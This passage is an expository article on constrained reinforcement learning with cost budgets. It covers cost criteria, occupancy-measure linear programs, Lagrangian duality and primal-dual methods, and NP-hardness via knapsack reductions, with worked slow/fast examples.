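# Constrained reinforcement learning with cost budgets: algorithms and approximation guarantees

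## Constrained decision processes, cost budgets and kinds of guarantee

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, in which every action brings a reward and a cost, and a budget limits the cost. For example, a car may have to reach another city as fast as possible on one tank of fuel. Saving time earns reward, the fuel burned is the cost, and the full tank is the budget. Solving a CMDP means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as the budget permits. Constrained reinforcement learning is the study of how a computer can find such policies, by calculation when it has a full model of the environment and by trial and error when it does not.

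The difficulty of finding an optimal policy depends on how the budget constraint is defined and which kinds of policy are allowed. If the cost only has to stay within budget on average, and the policy may choose actions at random, algorithms can find the exact optimum quickly. For most other versions, no fast exact algorithm is known, and researchers have turned to approximation algorithms with provable error bounds.

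Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process in his work on dynamic programming (McMahan, 2025, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein added side constraints in 1965 in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, and Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the systematic study of constraints to a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook. Altman (1999) gave the subject a unified treatment in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with engineering problems in mind such as minimising delay under a limit on losses. Chemical engineers now use constrained Markov decision processes to keep a process below a dangerous temperature, and the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls them the standard framework for that purpose.

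### The model without a budget

A finite-horizon Markov decision process has S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. At step h the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives the reward rₕ(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The word "Markov" refers to these probabilities, which depend on the current state, action and step and ignore how the agent got there. One complete pass through the H steps is a run. The value of a policy π is its mean total reward over runs:

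V(π) = E[ Σₕ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

Without a budget, the best policy is easy to compute. Let Vₕ(s) stand for the largest mean reward obtainable from step h onward, starting in state s. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. Every earlier value follows from the Bellman recursion:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ [ rₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ]

Backward induction computes these numbers from the last step to the first and records the best action each time. Each of the H·S·A combinations of step, state and action needs a sum over S next states, so the work grows as HS²A. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the same count for finding a minimum-cost policy.

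The example used from here on has one state, two steps and two actions. Each step, "slow" earns 1 and "fast" earns 3. Fast is the better action at both steps, worth 3 at the last step and 3 + 3 = 6 at the one before.

Backward induction produces a policy that picks one definite action for each state and step, and no more elaborate policy can do better. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contrasts this with the constrained case. Without constraints, the same policy is optimal from every starting point and needs neither history nor randomness, but under a budget the best policy may depend on all three.

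### Four ways to hold a policy to a budget

Now let each action also bring a cost cₕ, which may be random. A cost criterion C turns the costs of all possible runs into a number to compare with the budget B, and the problem becomes:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

With m constraints, C and B are lists of m numbers, and every inequality must hold. A policy that violates no constraint is feasible, and V\* is the best value among feasible policies.

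In the example, suppose the slow action costs nothing and the fast action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently at each step. The budget is B = 2. Taking the fast action twice gives a total cost of 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Whether this meets the budget depends on the criterion.

| Constraint | Condition | Best value | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[ Σₕ cₕ ] ≤ B | 6 | fast twice |
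| Chance, δ = 0.1 | P[ Σₕ cₕ > B ] ≤ δ | 5.4 | fast; after a cost of 2, fast again with probability 0.4 |
| Almost-sure | P[ Σₕ cₕ ≤ B ] = 1 | 5 | fast; after a cost of 2, slow |
| Anytime | P[ c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t ≤ H ] = 1 | 5 | fast; after a cost of 2, slow |

The expectation constraint applies to the mean cost, which for fast is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 per step. Two fast steps cost 2 on average, exactly the budget, so the full reward of 6 is still attainable. But a quarter of the runs cost 4, twice the budget.

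The almost-sure constraint rules those runs out. The only way to overspend is to play fast after a first cost of 2, which uses up the budget. The best policy therefore plays fast first, then plays slow if the first cost was 2 and fast otherwise. Its value is 3 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 5.

A chance constraint tolerates overspending in a fraction δ of runs. Suppose the policy plays fast first with probability p and, if that cost 2, plays fast again with probability q. An overspend requires all of this to happen and the second fast step to cost 2 as well, which has probability p·½·q·½ = pq/4. With δ = 0.1 this gives pq ≤ 0.4. A slow first step leaves room for a fast second one, for a total of 4, while a fast first step leads to a mean total of 5 + q. The value is therefore

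(1 − p)·4 + p·(5 + q) = 4 + p + pq ≤ 4 + 1 + 0.4 = 5.4

and p = 1, q = 0.4 attains it. The chance constraint counts overspends and ignores their size: a run that costs 4 weighs as much as a run that costs 400.

The anytime constraint gives the same answer as the almost-sure constraint here, because costs in the example are never negative and so the running total never falls. The two constraints can differ when costs can be negative. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the anytime constraint with the example of a vehicle whose tank is the budget and whose refuelling stops are negative costs. If the tank holds 2 units and the route burns 3 units before a stop that adds 2, the total cost is 3 − 2 = 1, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint. But the route violates the anytime constraint, because the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the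 stop.

Expectation and chance constraints also have anytime variants, which impose the same condition on the running total at every step. A single problem can also mix criteria. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expectation limit on carbon dioxide and a chance limit on wear and tear. This choice of limits seems sensible, because emissions add up over many trips, so their mean matters, whereas having enough fuel on average does not help a car that runs out during a trip.

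In the example, the constraint cannot be replaced by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and using backward induction. With a penalty of λ per unit, fast is worth 3 − λ on average and slow is worth 1. The optimum is therefore fast at both steps when λ < 2 and slow at both when λ > 2, while all policies tie at λ = 2. No penalty singles out the policy worth 5 or the policy worth 5.4. Similarly, McMahan argues in his thesis that adjusting the rewards cannot produce a precise probability of tyre failure for delivery routes where that probability must be low.

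### Memory and coin tosses

A history-dependent policy can use all the states, actions and costs so far in the run, while a Markovian policy uses only the current state and the step number. Either kind can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each history or each state and step, or randomised, in which case it may choose its action at random.

Under the almost-sure constraint, a policy that keeps track of the cost can earn 5 in the example, one more than any Markovian policy can. A Markovian policy's second action cannot depend on whether the first step cost 0 or 2, so if it gives fast any probability at both steps, some runs will cost 4 and violate the constraint. It must therefore always play slow at one of the two steps, which limits its value to 3 + 1 = 4. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand increases the gap to a thousand. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring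 the accumulated cost can be arbitrarily large under anytime constraints, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They explain that a policy that ignores it must either be too conservative or risk a violation.

Memory also helps under the chance constraint. A Markovian policy that plays fast with probabilities q₁ and q₂ at the two steps has value 2 + 2(q₁ + q₂) and overspends with probability q₁q₂/4. For δ = 0.1, the best such policy sets one probability to 1 and the other to 0.4, which gives a value of 4.8, compared with 5.4 with memory. Under expectation constraints, however, some randomised Markovian policy is always optimal, a classical result covered in Altman's book.

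Under an anytime constraint, randomising does not improve the best achievable value, and McMahan and Zhu give a short proof. The constraint must hold on every run that can occur, so every action that a feasible randomised policy might draw must be safe. Replacing each draw with whichever of its possible actions leads to the most reward therefore keeps the cost within budget and does not lower the value.

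That argument fails for chance constraints. A deterministic policy in the example must set q to 0 or 1. Since q = 1 exceeds the budget in a quarter of runs, the policy must use q = 0, which gives a reward of 5, 0.4 less than randomising allows. Randomising can also help under an expectation constraint, though it doesn't when B = 2. With a budget of 1.2, a randomised policy can play fast 1.2 times on average. Each fast step adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the mean cost, so the expected reward is 2 + 2·1.2 = 4.4. A deterministic policy can only average 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 fast steps (it averages 1.5 by choosing the second step based on the first step's random cost), so its highest expected reward within the budget is 4.

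McMahan (2024) argues that deterministic policies are easier to predict, implement and coordinate among several agents, and gives a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as an example of an undesirable stochastic policy. However, deterministic policies can earn less reward and take more computation to find.

### How a budget defeats backward induction

Backward induction works when the best action at a given state and step can be found in isolation, but a budget makes these choices depend on each other. In the example, consider a deterministic policy under an expectation constraint with B = 1.5. Playing fast first uses 1 unit of mean cost and leaves 0.5. Playing fast again after a first cost of 0 adds ½·1 = 0.5, because only half the runs get there. Playing fast again after a first cost of 2 also adds 0.5, so the budget allows only one of these. Whether fast is acceptable after a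 first cost of 0 therefore depends on what the policy would do after a first cost of 2, even though the two cannot occur in the same run. McMahan describes these as cyclic dependencies, because a decision's value can depend on the costs of both earlier and concurrent decisions, and no single backward pass can resolve them all.

Under an expectation constraint, an optimal plan can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation reached. With B = 2, the optimal plan under this constraint plays fast at the second step even after a first cost of 2, but replanning at that point with the remaining budget of 0 would lead to choosing slow. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found that when limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can be one that violates the principle, and that limits on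 each individual run do not cause this problem.

Backward induction works again for almost-sure and anytime constraints if the state includes the cost spent so far, which makes it an augmented state. In the example, two augmented states matter at the second step, "spent 0" with value 3 and "spent 2" with value 1. Backward induction then gives 3 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 5 for a fast start and 1 + 3 = 4 for a slow one, which recovers the right policy. However, for some costs, the number of different running totals, and so of augmented states, can double with every step.

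### Hardness and approximation

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid takes seconds, but filling one in can take far longer. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described it as still unsettled on 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on every input, though particular inputs may be easy, as the slow/fast example is.

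*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarises the known hardness results. Finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is NP-hard even with one constraint. Allowing randomised policies removes the hardness only for expectation constraints, where linear programming finds the optimum in polynomial time. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

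The realistic aim is therefore to come close, with either an additive or a relative error. For a cost, an additive error of ε means at most B + ε, and a relative error of ε means at most B(1 + ε). With B = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limits are 2.1 and 2.2. Additive errors depend on units, because a margin of 0.1 is ten cents if costs are in dollars and a tenth of a cent if they are in cents. Relative errors avoid this but leave no margin when B = 0. For rewards, the corresponding lower bounds are V\* − ε and V\*(1 − ε).

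A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm that gets within any chosen error ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. If the running time grows as (n/ε)² for inputs of size n, halving the error makes the algorithm four times slower. An algorithm whose running time grows as n^(1/ε) is also polynomial for each fixed ε, but it is not an FPTAS, and at ε = 0.01 its running time grows as n^100, which is impractical. In constrained problems, an FPTAS usually finds a policy that earns slightly less than the optimal reward but stays within the budget. McMahan (2024) constructs such a scheme for deterministic policies under a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint.

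For chance constraints, or for several constraints at once, even a feasible policy can be NP-hard to find, so some slack in the budget is unavoidable. An (α, β)-bicriteria approximation allows slack on both sides. It is a policy π with

V(π) ≥ V\* − α and C(π) ≤ B + β

An exact solution is the case (0, 0), and an FPTAS that respects the budget achieves (ε, 0). The main algorithm of McMahan's 2025 paper achieves (0, ε), meaning that it loses no reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. According to the published abstract, matching lower bounds make this the best possible guarantee for such a general class of constraints unless P = NP. By definition, a bicriteria algorithm may also report, correctly, that no feasible policy exists, but it doesn't have to detect this. If every policy slightly exceeds the budget, the algorithm may return one whose cost lies between B and B + ε, so a returned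 policy doesn't prove that the original budget was achievable.

The 0 in (0, ε) means that the returned policy earns at least V\*, the best reward among policies that obey the budget B. The returned policy may spend more than B, and it need not be the best policy for the budget it actually uses. Suppose the example has an almost-sure constraint with B = 3.9, and ε = 0.1. No feasible policy can risk a cost of 4, so V\* = 5. Playing fast twice earns 6 and never costs more than 4.0, which the guarantee allows, but an algorithm that returns the policy worth 5 also satisfies the guarantee.

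The meaning of ε depends on the type of constraint. Under an almost-sure constraint with B = 2 and ε = 0.1, no run that can occur costs more than 2.1. Under an expectation constraint with the same values, the mean cost is at most 2.1, but individual runs may still cost 4. For chance constraints, McMahan's guarantee loosens both the budget and the probability limit, so the probability that the cost exceeds B + ε is at most δ + ε. This additive margin can greatly weaken the guarantee when δ is small. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the permitted probability of exceeding B + ε is 0.011, eleven times the original limit.

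Running a (0, ε) algorithm with the budget B − ε keeps the result within B, but the reward guarantee then refers to the best policy for the smaller budget, which can be far worse. In the example with an almost-sure constraint and B = 2, cutting the budget to 1.9 makes even a single fast step too risky, and the best value drops from 5 to 2. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are a general feature of anytime constraints, where the optimal value is a discontinuous function of costs and budgets. With an expectation constraint and randomised policies, the same cut lowers the optimum only from 6 to 2 + 2·1.9 = 5.8.

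## Expected-cost budgets with randomised policies

When the budget limits expected cost, linear programming finds the best randomised policy exactly and in polynomial time. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Action probabilities do not fit this form because the chance of reaching a state at step 3 depends on the product of the probabilities chosen at steps 1 and 2, but a change of variables removes these products.

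### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The new unknowns form the policy's occupancy measure, a table with one number for each step, state and action:

qₕ(s, a) = P[ sₕ = s and aₕ = a ]

The quantity qₕ(s, a) is the probability that a run is in state s at step h and takes action a. A run collects the reward rₕ(s, a) with this probability, so the policy's mean total reward is the sum of qₕ(s, a)·rₕ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. Its mean total cost is the same sum with the cost cₕ(s, a) in place of rₕ(s, a). If a cost is random, only its mean matters, so cₕ(s, a) denotes that mean in this section.

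Not every table of numbers belongs to a policy. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write out the program for a finite horizon. With rewards to maximise, m budgets B₁, …, Bₘ and a start state s₁, it reads:

maximise Σₕ,ₛ,ₐ qₕ(s, a) · rₕ(s, a)

subject to

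- cost: Σₕ,ₛ,ₐ qₕ(s, a) · cᵢₕ(s, a) ≤ Bᵢ for each constraint i
- start: Σₐ q₁(s, a) = 1 for s = s₁, and 0 for every other state
- flow: Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ Pₕ₋₁(s | s′, a′) · qₕ₋₁(s′, a′) for each state s and each step h ≥ 2
- sign: qₕ(s, a) ≥ 0 for all h, s and a

A solution gives the policy directly. In state s at step h, the policy takes each action in proportion to its entry in the table:

πₕ(a | s) = qₕ(s, a) / Σₐ′ qₕ(s, a′)

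If the denominator is 0, the policy never reaches that state at that step, and any action will do.

The same formula explains why memory does not help under an expectation constraint. Applying it to the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy gives a Markovian policy. Both policies start in the same state. If they are equally likely to reach each state at step h, then by the formula they are equally likely to take each action there, and so equally likely to reach each state at step h + 1. They therefore have the same occupancy measure, and hence the same mean reward and cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves the corresponding result for the infinite-horizon discounted setting.

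The program has HSA unknowns and HS + m conditions besides the sign conditions. With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, it has 10,000 unknowns and 2,000 start and flow equations. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but Efroni and colleagues expect this one to take too much computation to be practical when the number of states is very large.

The same occupancy measure must account for the reward and every cost. This works in the finite-horizon program because it allows rewards and costs to vary arbitrarily from step to step. In the infinite-horizon discounted version, however, a single occupancy measure is not enough when constraints discount the future at different rates. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports Feinberg's 2000 proof that even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard in that case.

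### How much randomness an optimum needs

An optimal policy needs little randomness, with at most one extra action per constraint compared with a deterministic policy. This is because the feasible solutions of a linear program form a polytope, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at one of the corners, and possibly at other points too. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations, where a cost constraint counts as an equation if the solution uses the whole budget.

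Each step-state pair that the policy reaches has one start or flow equation and at least one positive entry, because the policy must take some action there. Matching each of these equations with one positive entry leaves only the m cost constraints, which allow at most m more. The policy therefore randomises in at most m of these pairs. Without cost constraints there are no extra entries, so every corner is a deterministic policy and backward induction never needs to randomise.

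In the two-step example from the previous section, with a budget of 1.2, playing fast with probability 0.6 at both steps earns 4.4. Playing fast for certain at the first step and with probability 0.2 at the second also earns 4.4. Both solutions are optimal, but only the second is a corner, and it randomises at only one step.

Altman's book derives such bounds for discounted and long-run average costs, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) extends the discounted result to infinitely many states. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that overlapping constraints need even less randomness, since a mixture of r + 1 deterministic policies is enough if the constraints that bind at the optimum span only r dimensions.

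With such a mixture, the agent randomises only at the start of the run, when it draws one of several deterministic policies to follow to the end. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) proves that m + 1 deterministic policies suffice for discounted problems, and that they can be ordered so that consecutive policies differ in a single state. In the two-step example, the agent plays fast twice with probability 0.2, and fast then slow with probability 0.8. The mean cost is 0.2·2 + 0.8·1 = 1.2, and the mean reward is 0.2·6 + 0.8·4 = 4.4, as before.

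### A price on cost

A smaller example, with one step and a budget of B = 1, shows the role of randomness. Slow earns 1 and costs 0, while fast earns 3 and always costs 2. A deterministic policy must choose slow to stay within the budget, so it earns 1. A policy that plays fast with probability p earns 1 + 2p on average, at a mean cost of 2p. The budget allows p up to ½, which raises the mean earnings to 2. At p = ½, each run is equally likely to cost 0 or 2, which is twice the budget.

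A price on cost gives another way to find the value 2. The Lagrangian charges the policy λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost and credits it with the price of the whole budget:

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ·(B − C(π))

In the example this becomes

L(p, λ) = 1 + 2p + λ(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)·1 + p·(3 − 2λ) + λ

For a fixed price, slow is worth 1 and fast is worth 3 − 2λ. The best response is whichever is worth more, and the value it reaches is the dual function:

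d(λ) = max(1, 3 − 2λ) + λ

| Price λ | Slow is worth | Fast is worth | Best response | Its mean cost | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | fast | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | fast | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | any mix | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | slow | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | slow | 0 | 3 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ B, so λ·(B − C(π)) cannot be negative, and d(λ) ≥ L(π, λ) ≥ V(π). The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, which is 2, at λ = 1. The best feasible randomised policy also earns 2, so for randomised policies the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible value, is 0.

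The dual function is the same for deterministic policies, because slow or fast maximises the Lagrangian at every multiplier. The lowest upper bound over all multipliers is therefore still 2, but the best feasible deterministic policy has a reward of 1, so the duality gap is 1.

The duality gap depends on how the optimal value changes with the budget B. The best randomised policy earns 1 + B for budgets between 0 and 2, and the slope of this line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, 1. The best deterministic policy earns 1 until the budget reaches 2, when its value jumps to 3. Each multiplier corresponds to a straight line that lies on or above the graph of the optimal value. At B = 1, such a line can touch the randomised graph but not the deterministic one, because it must be at least 1 at B = 0 and at least 3 at B = 2.

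*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the general theorem for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The proof takes optimal policies for two different budgets and averages their occupancy measures. The result is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of those of the two original policies. The optimal value at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two optimal values, so the optimal value is a concave function of the budget. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity rules out a duality gap.

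With finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory gives a zero gap whenever a feasible policy exists. Slater's condition is still useful because it limits the price. Suppose that some policy earns V₀ and stays below the budget by the Slater constant ζ, the largest margin any policy can achieve. At the optimal price λ\*, the Lagrangian of this policy is at least V₀ + λ\*ζ and cannot exceed V\*. Hence

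λ\* ≤ (V\* − V₀) / ζ

In the example, slow leaves a margin of 1, so the bound is (2 − 1)/1 = 1, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The bound also limits how much reward a small budget cut can lose. If the budget falls by β, an agent can follow the old optimal policy with probability 1 − β/ζ and the low-cost policy otherwise. This mixture meets the new budget and loses at most (V\* − V₀)·β/ζ in reward, so the optimal value cannot drop suddenly as it can under anytime constraints.

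Zero duality gap also requires a single, known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transition probabilities in which the gap is positive even with randomised policies. The gap disappears when the upper and lower values of the uncertain probability are equal.

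### Why the right price does not give the right policy

Backward induction on the reward minus λ times the cost can fail to find an optimal policy, even when the duality gap is zero and λ is the optimal multiplier. In the two-step example, no penalty worked because slow and fast tie at λ = 1, so backward induction may return either instead of the optimal mix.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but a policy that maximises it there may not be optimal. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third, the base. From the base it must move to one of the other two regions, and from there it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with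 equal probability is optimal because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

Suppose the agent instead receives 1 for each step at the base and a fixed bonus for each step in either region, where the two regions can have different bonuses. No choice of bonuses makes the agent prefer the policy it should follow. If both bonuses are below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same.

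Such ties are unavoidable whenever only a randomised policy is optimal. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy must tie with the randomised one. Among the policies that are optimal for a positive multiplier, one whose expected cost is exactly B is also optimal for the constrained problem. With a single constraint, a planner can mix two of these policies, one that costs less than B and one that costs more, so that the mean cost equals B. Slow and fast, with costs of 0 and 2, each get a weight of one half when B = 1.

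### Averaging the policies

Many algorithms search for the price and the policy together, because each round then requires only an unconstrained problem instead of a large linear program. Dual descent computes a best response πₖ to the current price and then adjusts the price according to the overspend, with a step size η:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η·(C(πₖ) − B))

In the one-step example, suppose the step size η is 0.4 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. Fast is the best response when the multiplier is 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The multiplier then reaches 1.2, where slow is best, and falls back to 0.8, where fast is best again. The policy alternates between fast and slow from then on, so stopping the algorithm always yields one of the two instead of the optimal mix.

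The average approaches the optimum. The algorithm picks fast in 6 of the first 10 rounds and slow in the other 4, for a mean cost of 1.2. It picks fast in 51 of the first 100, for a mean cost of 1.02. This happens because every overspend raises the price by η times its size. Starting from a price of 0, the average overspend after K rounds is therefore at most λ_K/(ηK), which shrinks as K grows if the price stays bounded.

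But the reward error grows with the step size. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) balances the two errors with a step size proportional to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Its algorithm returns a mixture policy, which draws one of the K policies at random.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture requires storing all K policies and satisfies the constraint only on average over the draw. An operator who draws one policy and keeps using it may get the policy "fast", which has a cost of 2 on every run.

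With a full model and few enough states, a planner can avoid both problems by averaging the K occupancy measures and computing a single Markovian policy from the result. Averaging the action probabilities in each state can give a different policy. Suppose one policy always enters a room and plays fast there, while another never enters but would play slow inside. Picking one of the two with equal probability at the start of each run leads to fast play in half of all runs. Averaging their action probabilities gives an agent that enters half the time and then plays fast half the time, so it plays fast in only a quarter of all runs. For policies stored as neural networks, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that a compact description of the average is hard to find.

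Their own solution keeps adjusting the Lagrange multipliers while the agent acts. The agent learns in advance a best response to every value of the multipliers, whose current values then record how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the long-run averages along a single infinite run meet every constraint with probability 1, with a loss of reward proportional to the step size. In a simulation with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

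### Regularising the problem

Other algorithms change the problem slightly so that the last policy is itself nearly optimal. The usual change is an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness with weight τ. In the one-step example, the best response to a price λ becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − 2λ)/τ))

Each value of λ now has exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with λ. With τ = 0.1, p falls from 0.88 at λ = 0.9 to ½ at λ = 1 and 0.12 at λ = 1.1. If λ settles near 1, the policy is therefore close to the optimal mix.

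The bonus distorts the solution when randomness is not needed. With a budget of 3, always playing fast stays within the budget and earns 3, but with τ = 0.5 the regularised policy plays fast only 98.2 percent of the time and earns 2.96. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes the mean cost more sensitive to λ, so λ must be updated more carefully. Near λ = 1, an error of 0.01 in λ changes the mean cost by about 0.1 when τ = 0.1, and by about 1 percent of the budget when τ = 1.

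Some methods also penalise large values of the multiplier λ, which stabilises the search but lets the mean cost slightly exceed the budget B. With a penalty of (μ/2)·λ², the solution has a mean cost of B + μλ whenever λ is positive, or about 1.1 in the example with μ = 0.1. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding and Zhang, 2023) uses both kinds of regularisation and proves that the policies themselves converge to an optimal constrained policy, while the multiplier and policy change at similar speeds.

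Lu and colleagues improve the known running times for discounted problems with several constraints, without assuming that runs can start in every state. Their dual descent method solves each regularised problem almost exactly before it updates the Lagrange multipliers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates for errors proportional to ε in both reward and cost. A simpler version updates the policy once per multiplier update and needs about 1/ε^3.5 policy updates if it starts from a good policy. By their comparison, an earlier finite-horizon method that also avoids the assumption about starting states needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates.

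Whether the policy converges also depends on the relative speed of the policy and Lagrange multiplier updates. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, without regularisation. When the policy changes much more slowly than the multiplier, it converges to the optimal mix of actions after long oscillations. When the multiplier changes more slowly, which the post describes as the usual choice in the literature, the policy keeps oscillating between the two deterministic policies.

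### Single runs and fixed policies

Even an exact solution of the linear program guarantees little about the cost of any single run. If costs are never negative, a mean cost of at most B guarantees only that at most half of all runs cost 2B or more, and at most a tenth cost 10B or more. In the one-step example, exactly half of the runs cost 2B. A policy that costs 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise also satisfies a budget of 1. Such variation may be acceptable for an electricity bill that averages out over many days, but not for a dose of medicine.

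Randomised policies are also hard to justify to the people they affect. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that a website that decides at random what each customer sees raises questions about accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Storing the pseudorandom numbers makes the decisions repeatable, but it does not explain why one customer got a worse result than another.

When the same task recurs many times, a fixed schedule can sometimes replace randomisation. In the one-step example, alternating between slow and fast gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 2. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that such a rotating schedule is optimal for long-run averages under a single constraint, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states. However,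 individual runs still exceed the budget, and the policy still treats identical situations differently.

A user who needs one fixed action for each situation may have to give up almost all the reward achievable within the budget. With a budget of 1.99 in the one-step example, a randomised policy plays fast 99.5 percent of the time and earns 2.99, while a deterministic policy still earns 1. The linear program can be adapted to find the best deterministic Markovian policy by allowing only one positive entry for each step and state. This condition turns it into a mixed-integer program, and McMahan (2024) classes methods for solving such programs as exact but inefficient.

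## Why exact solutions are hard to compute

A reduction proves that a problem is hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. A fast algorithm that solved every constrained Markov decision process exactly would therefore also solve the known problem quickly. In most of the reductions below, the environment is deterministic, so the difficulty comes from the budget alone.

### Packing a knapsack

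In the knapsack problem, a hiker has n items, each with a value and a weight, and wants the most valuable selection that weighs at most B. McMahan and Zhu turn this into a CMDP with one state, two actions, n steps and a budget of B. At step i the agent either packs item i, receiving a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, or leaves it behind, receiving no reward and no cost. A deterministic policy is then a list of items to pack, and it satisfies the anytime constraint exactly when those items weigh at most B in total.

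Suppose the weight limit is 10. Item 1 is worth 10 and weighs 6, while items 2 and 3 are each worth 7 and weigh 5. Item 1 has the highest value and the highest value per unit of weight, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others. The best selection is items 2 and 3, worth 14. Whether to pack item 1 depends on how well the later items fill the remaining space, and with many items there are many combinations to compare.

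McMahan and Zhu conclude that anytime-constrained problems are NP-hard even with one state, two actions, and known non-negative integer rewards and costs. The problems remain NP-hard if the agent only has to choose a fixed list of actions in advance. They also remain NP-hard if rewards and costs must be the same at every step, provided there are at least H states, because the agent can then move through a chain of states with one item in each.

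The hardness depends on large numbers. With a limit of 10, a table of the best value for each remaining capacity from 0 to 10 solves the problem quickly, and this method generally takes about n·B operations. A 50-digit limit takes only 50 symbols to write down, but its table would need about 10⁵⁰ columns. Listing only the totals that occur may not help either, because every selection has a different total if the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. McMahan and Zhu ran an exact method of this kind on random knapsack-like problems, and it took over a minute with only 15 steps, where up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals can occur.

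### Why randomising does not help

The knapsack problem becomes easy under an expectation constraint, because a randomised policy can pack an item with some probability. The agent packs item 1 for certain and item 2 with probability 0.8, which gives a mean weight of 6 + 0.8·5 = 10 and a mean value of 10 + 0.8·7 = 15.6. This value is higher than that of any selection that fits the budget. In general, the agent packs items in descending order of value per unit of weight until one doesn't fit, then packs that item with the probability that uses up the remaining budget.

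Under an anytime constraint this policy is infeasible, since 80 percent of its runs weigh 11. Randomising does not raise the best achievable value under such constraints, and McMahan and Zhu prove this by turning any randomised policy π into a deterministic policy π′:

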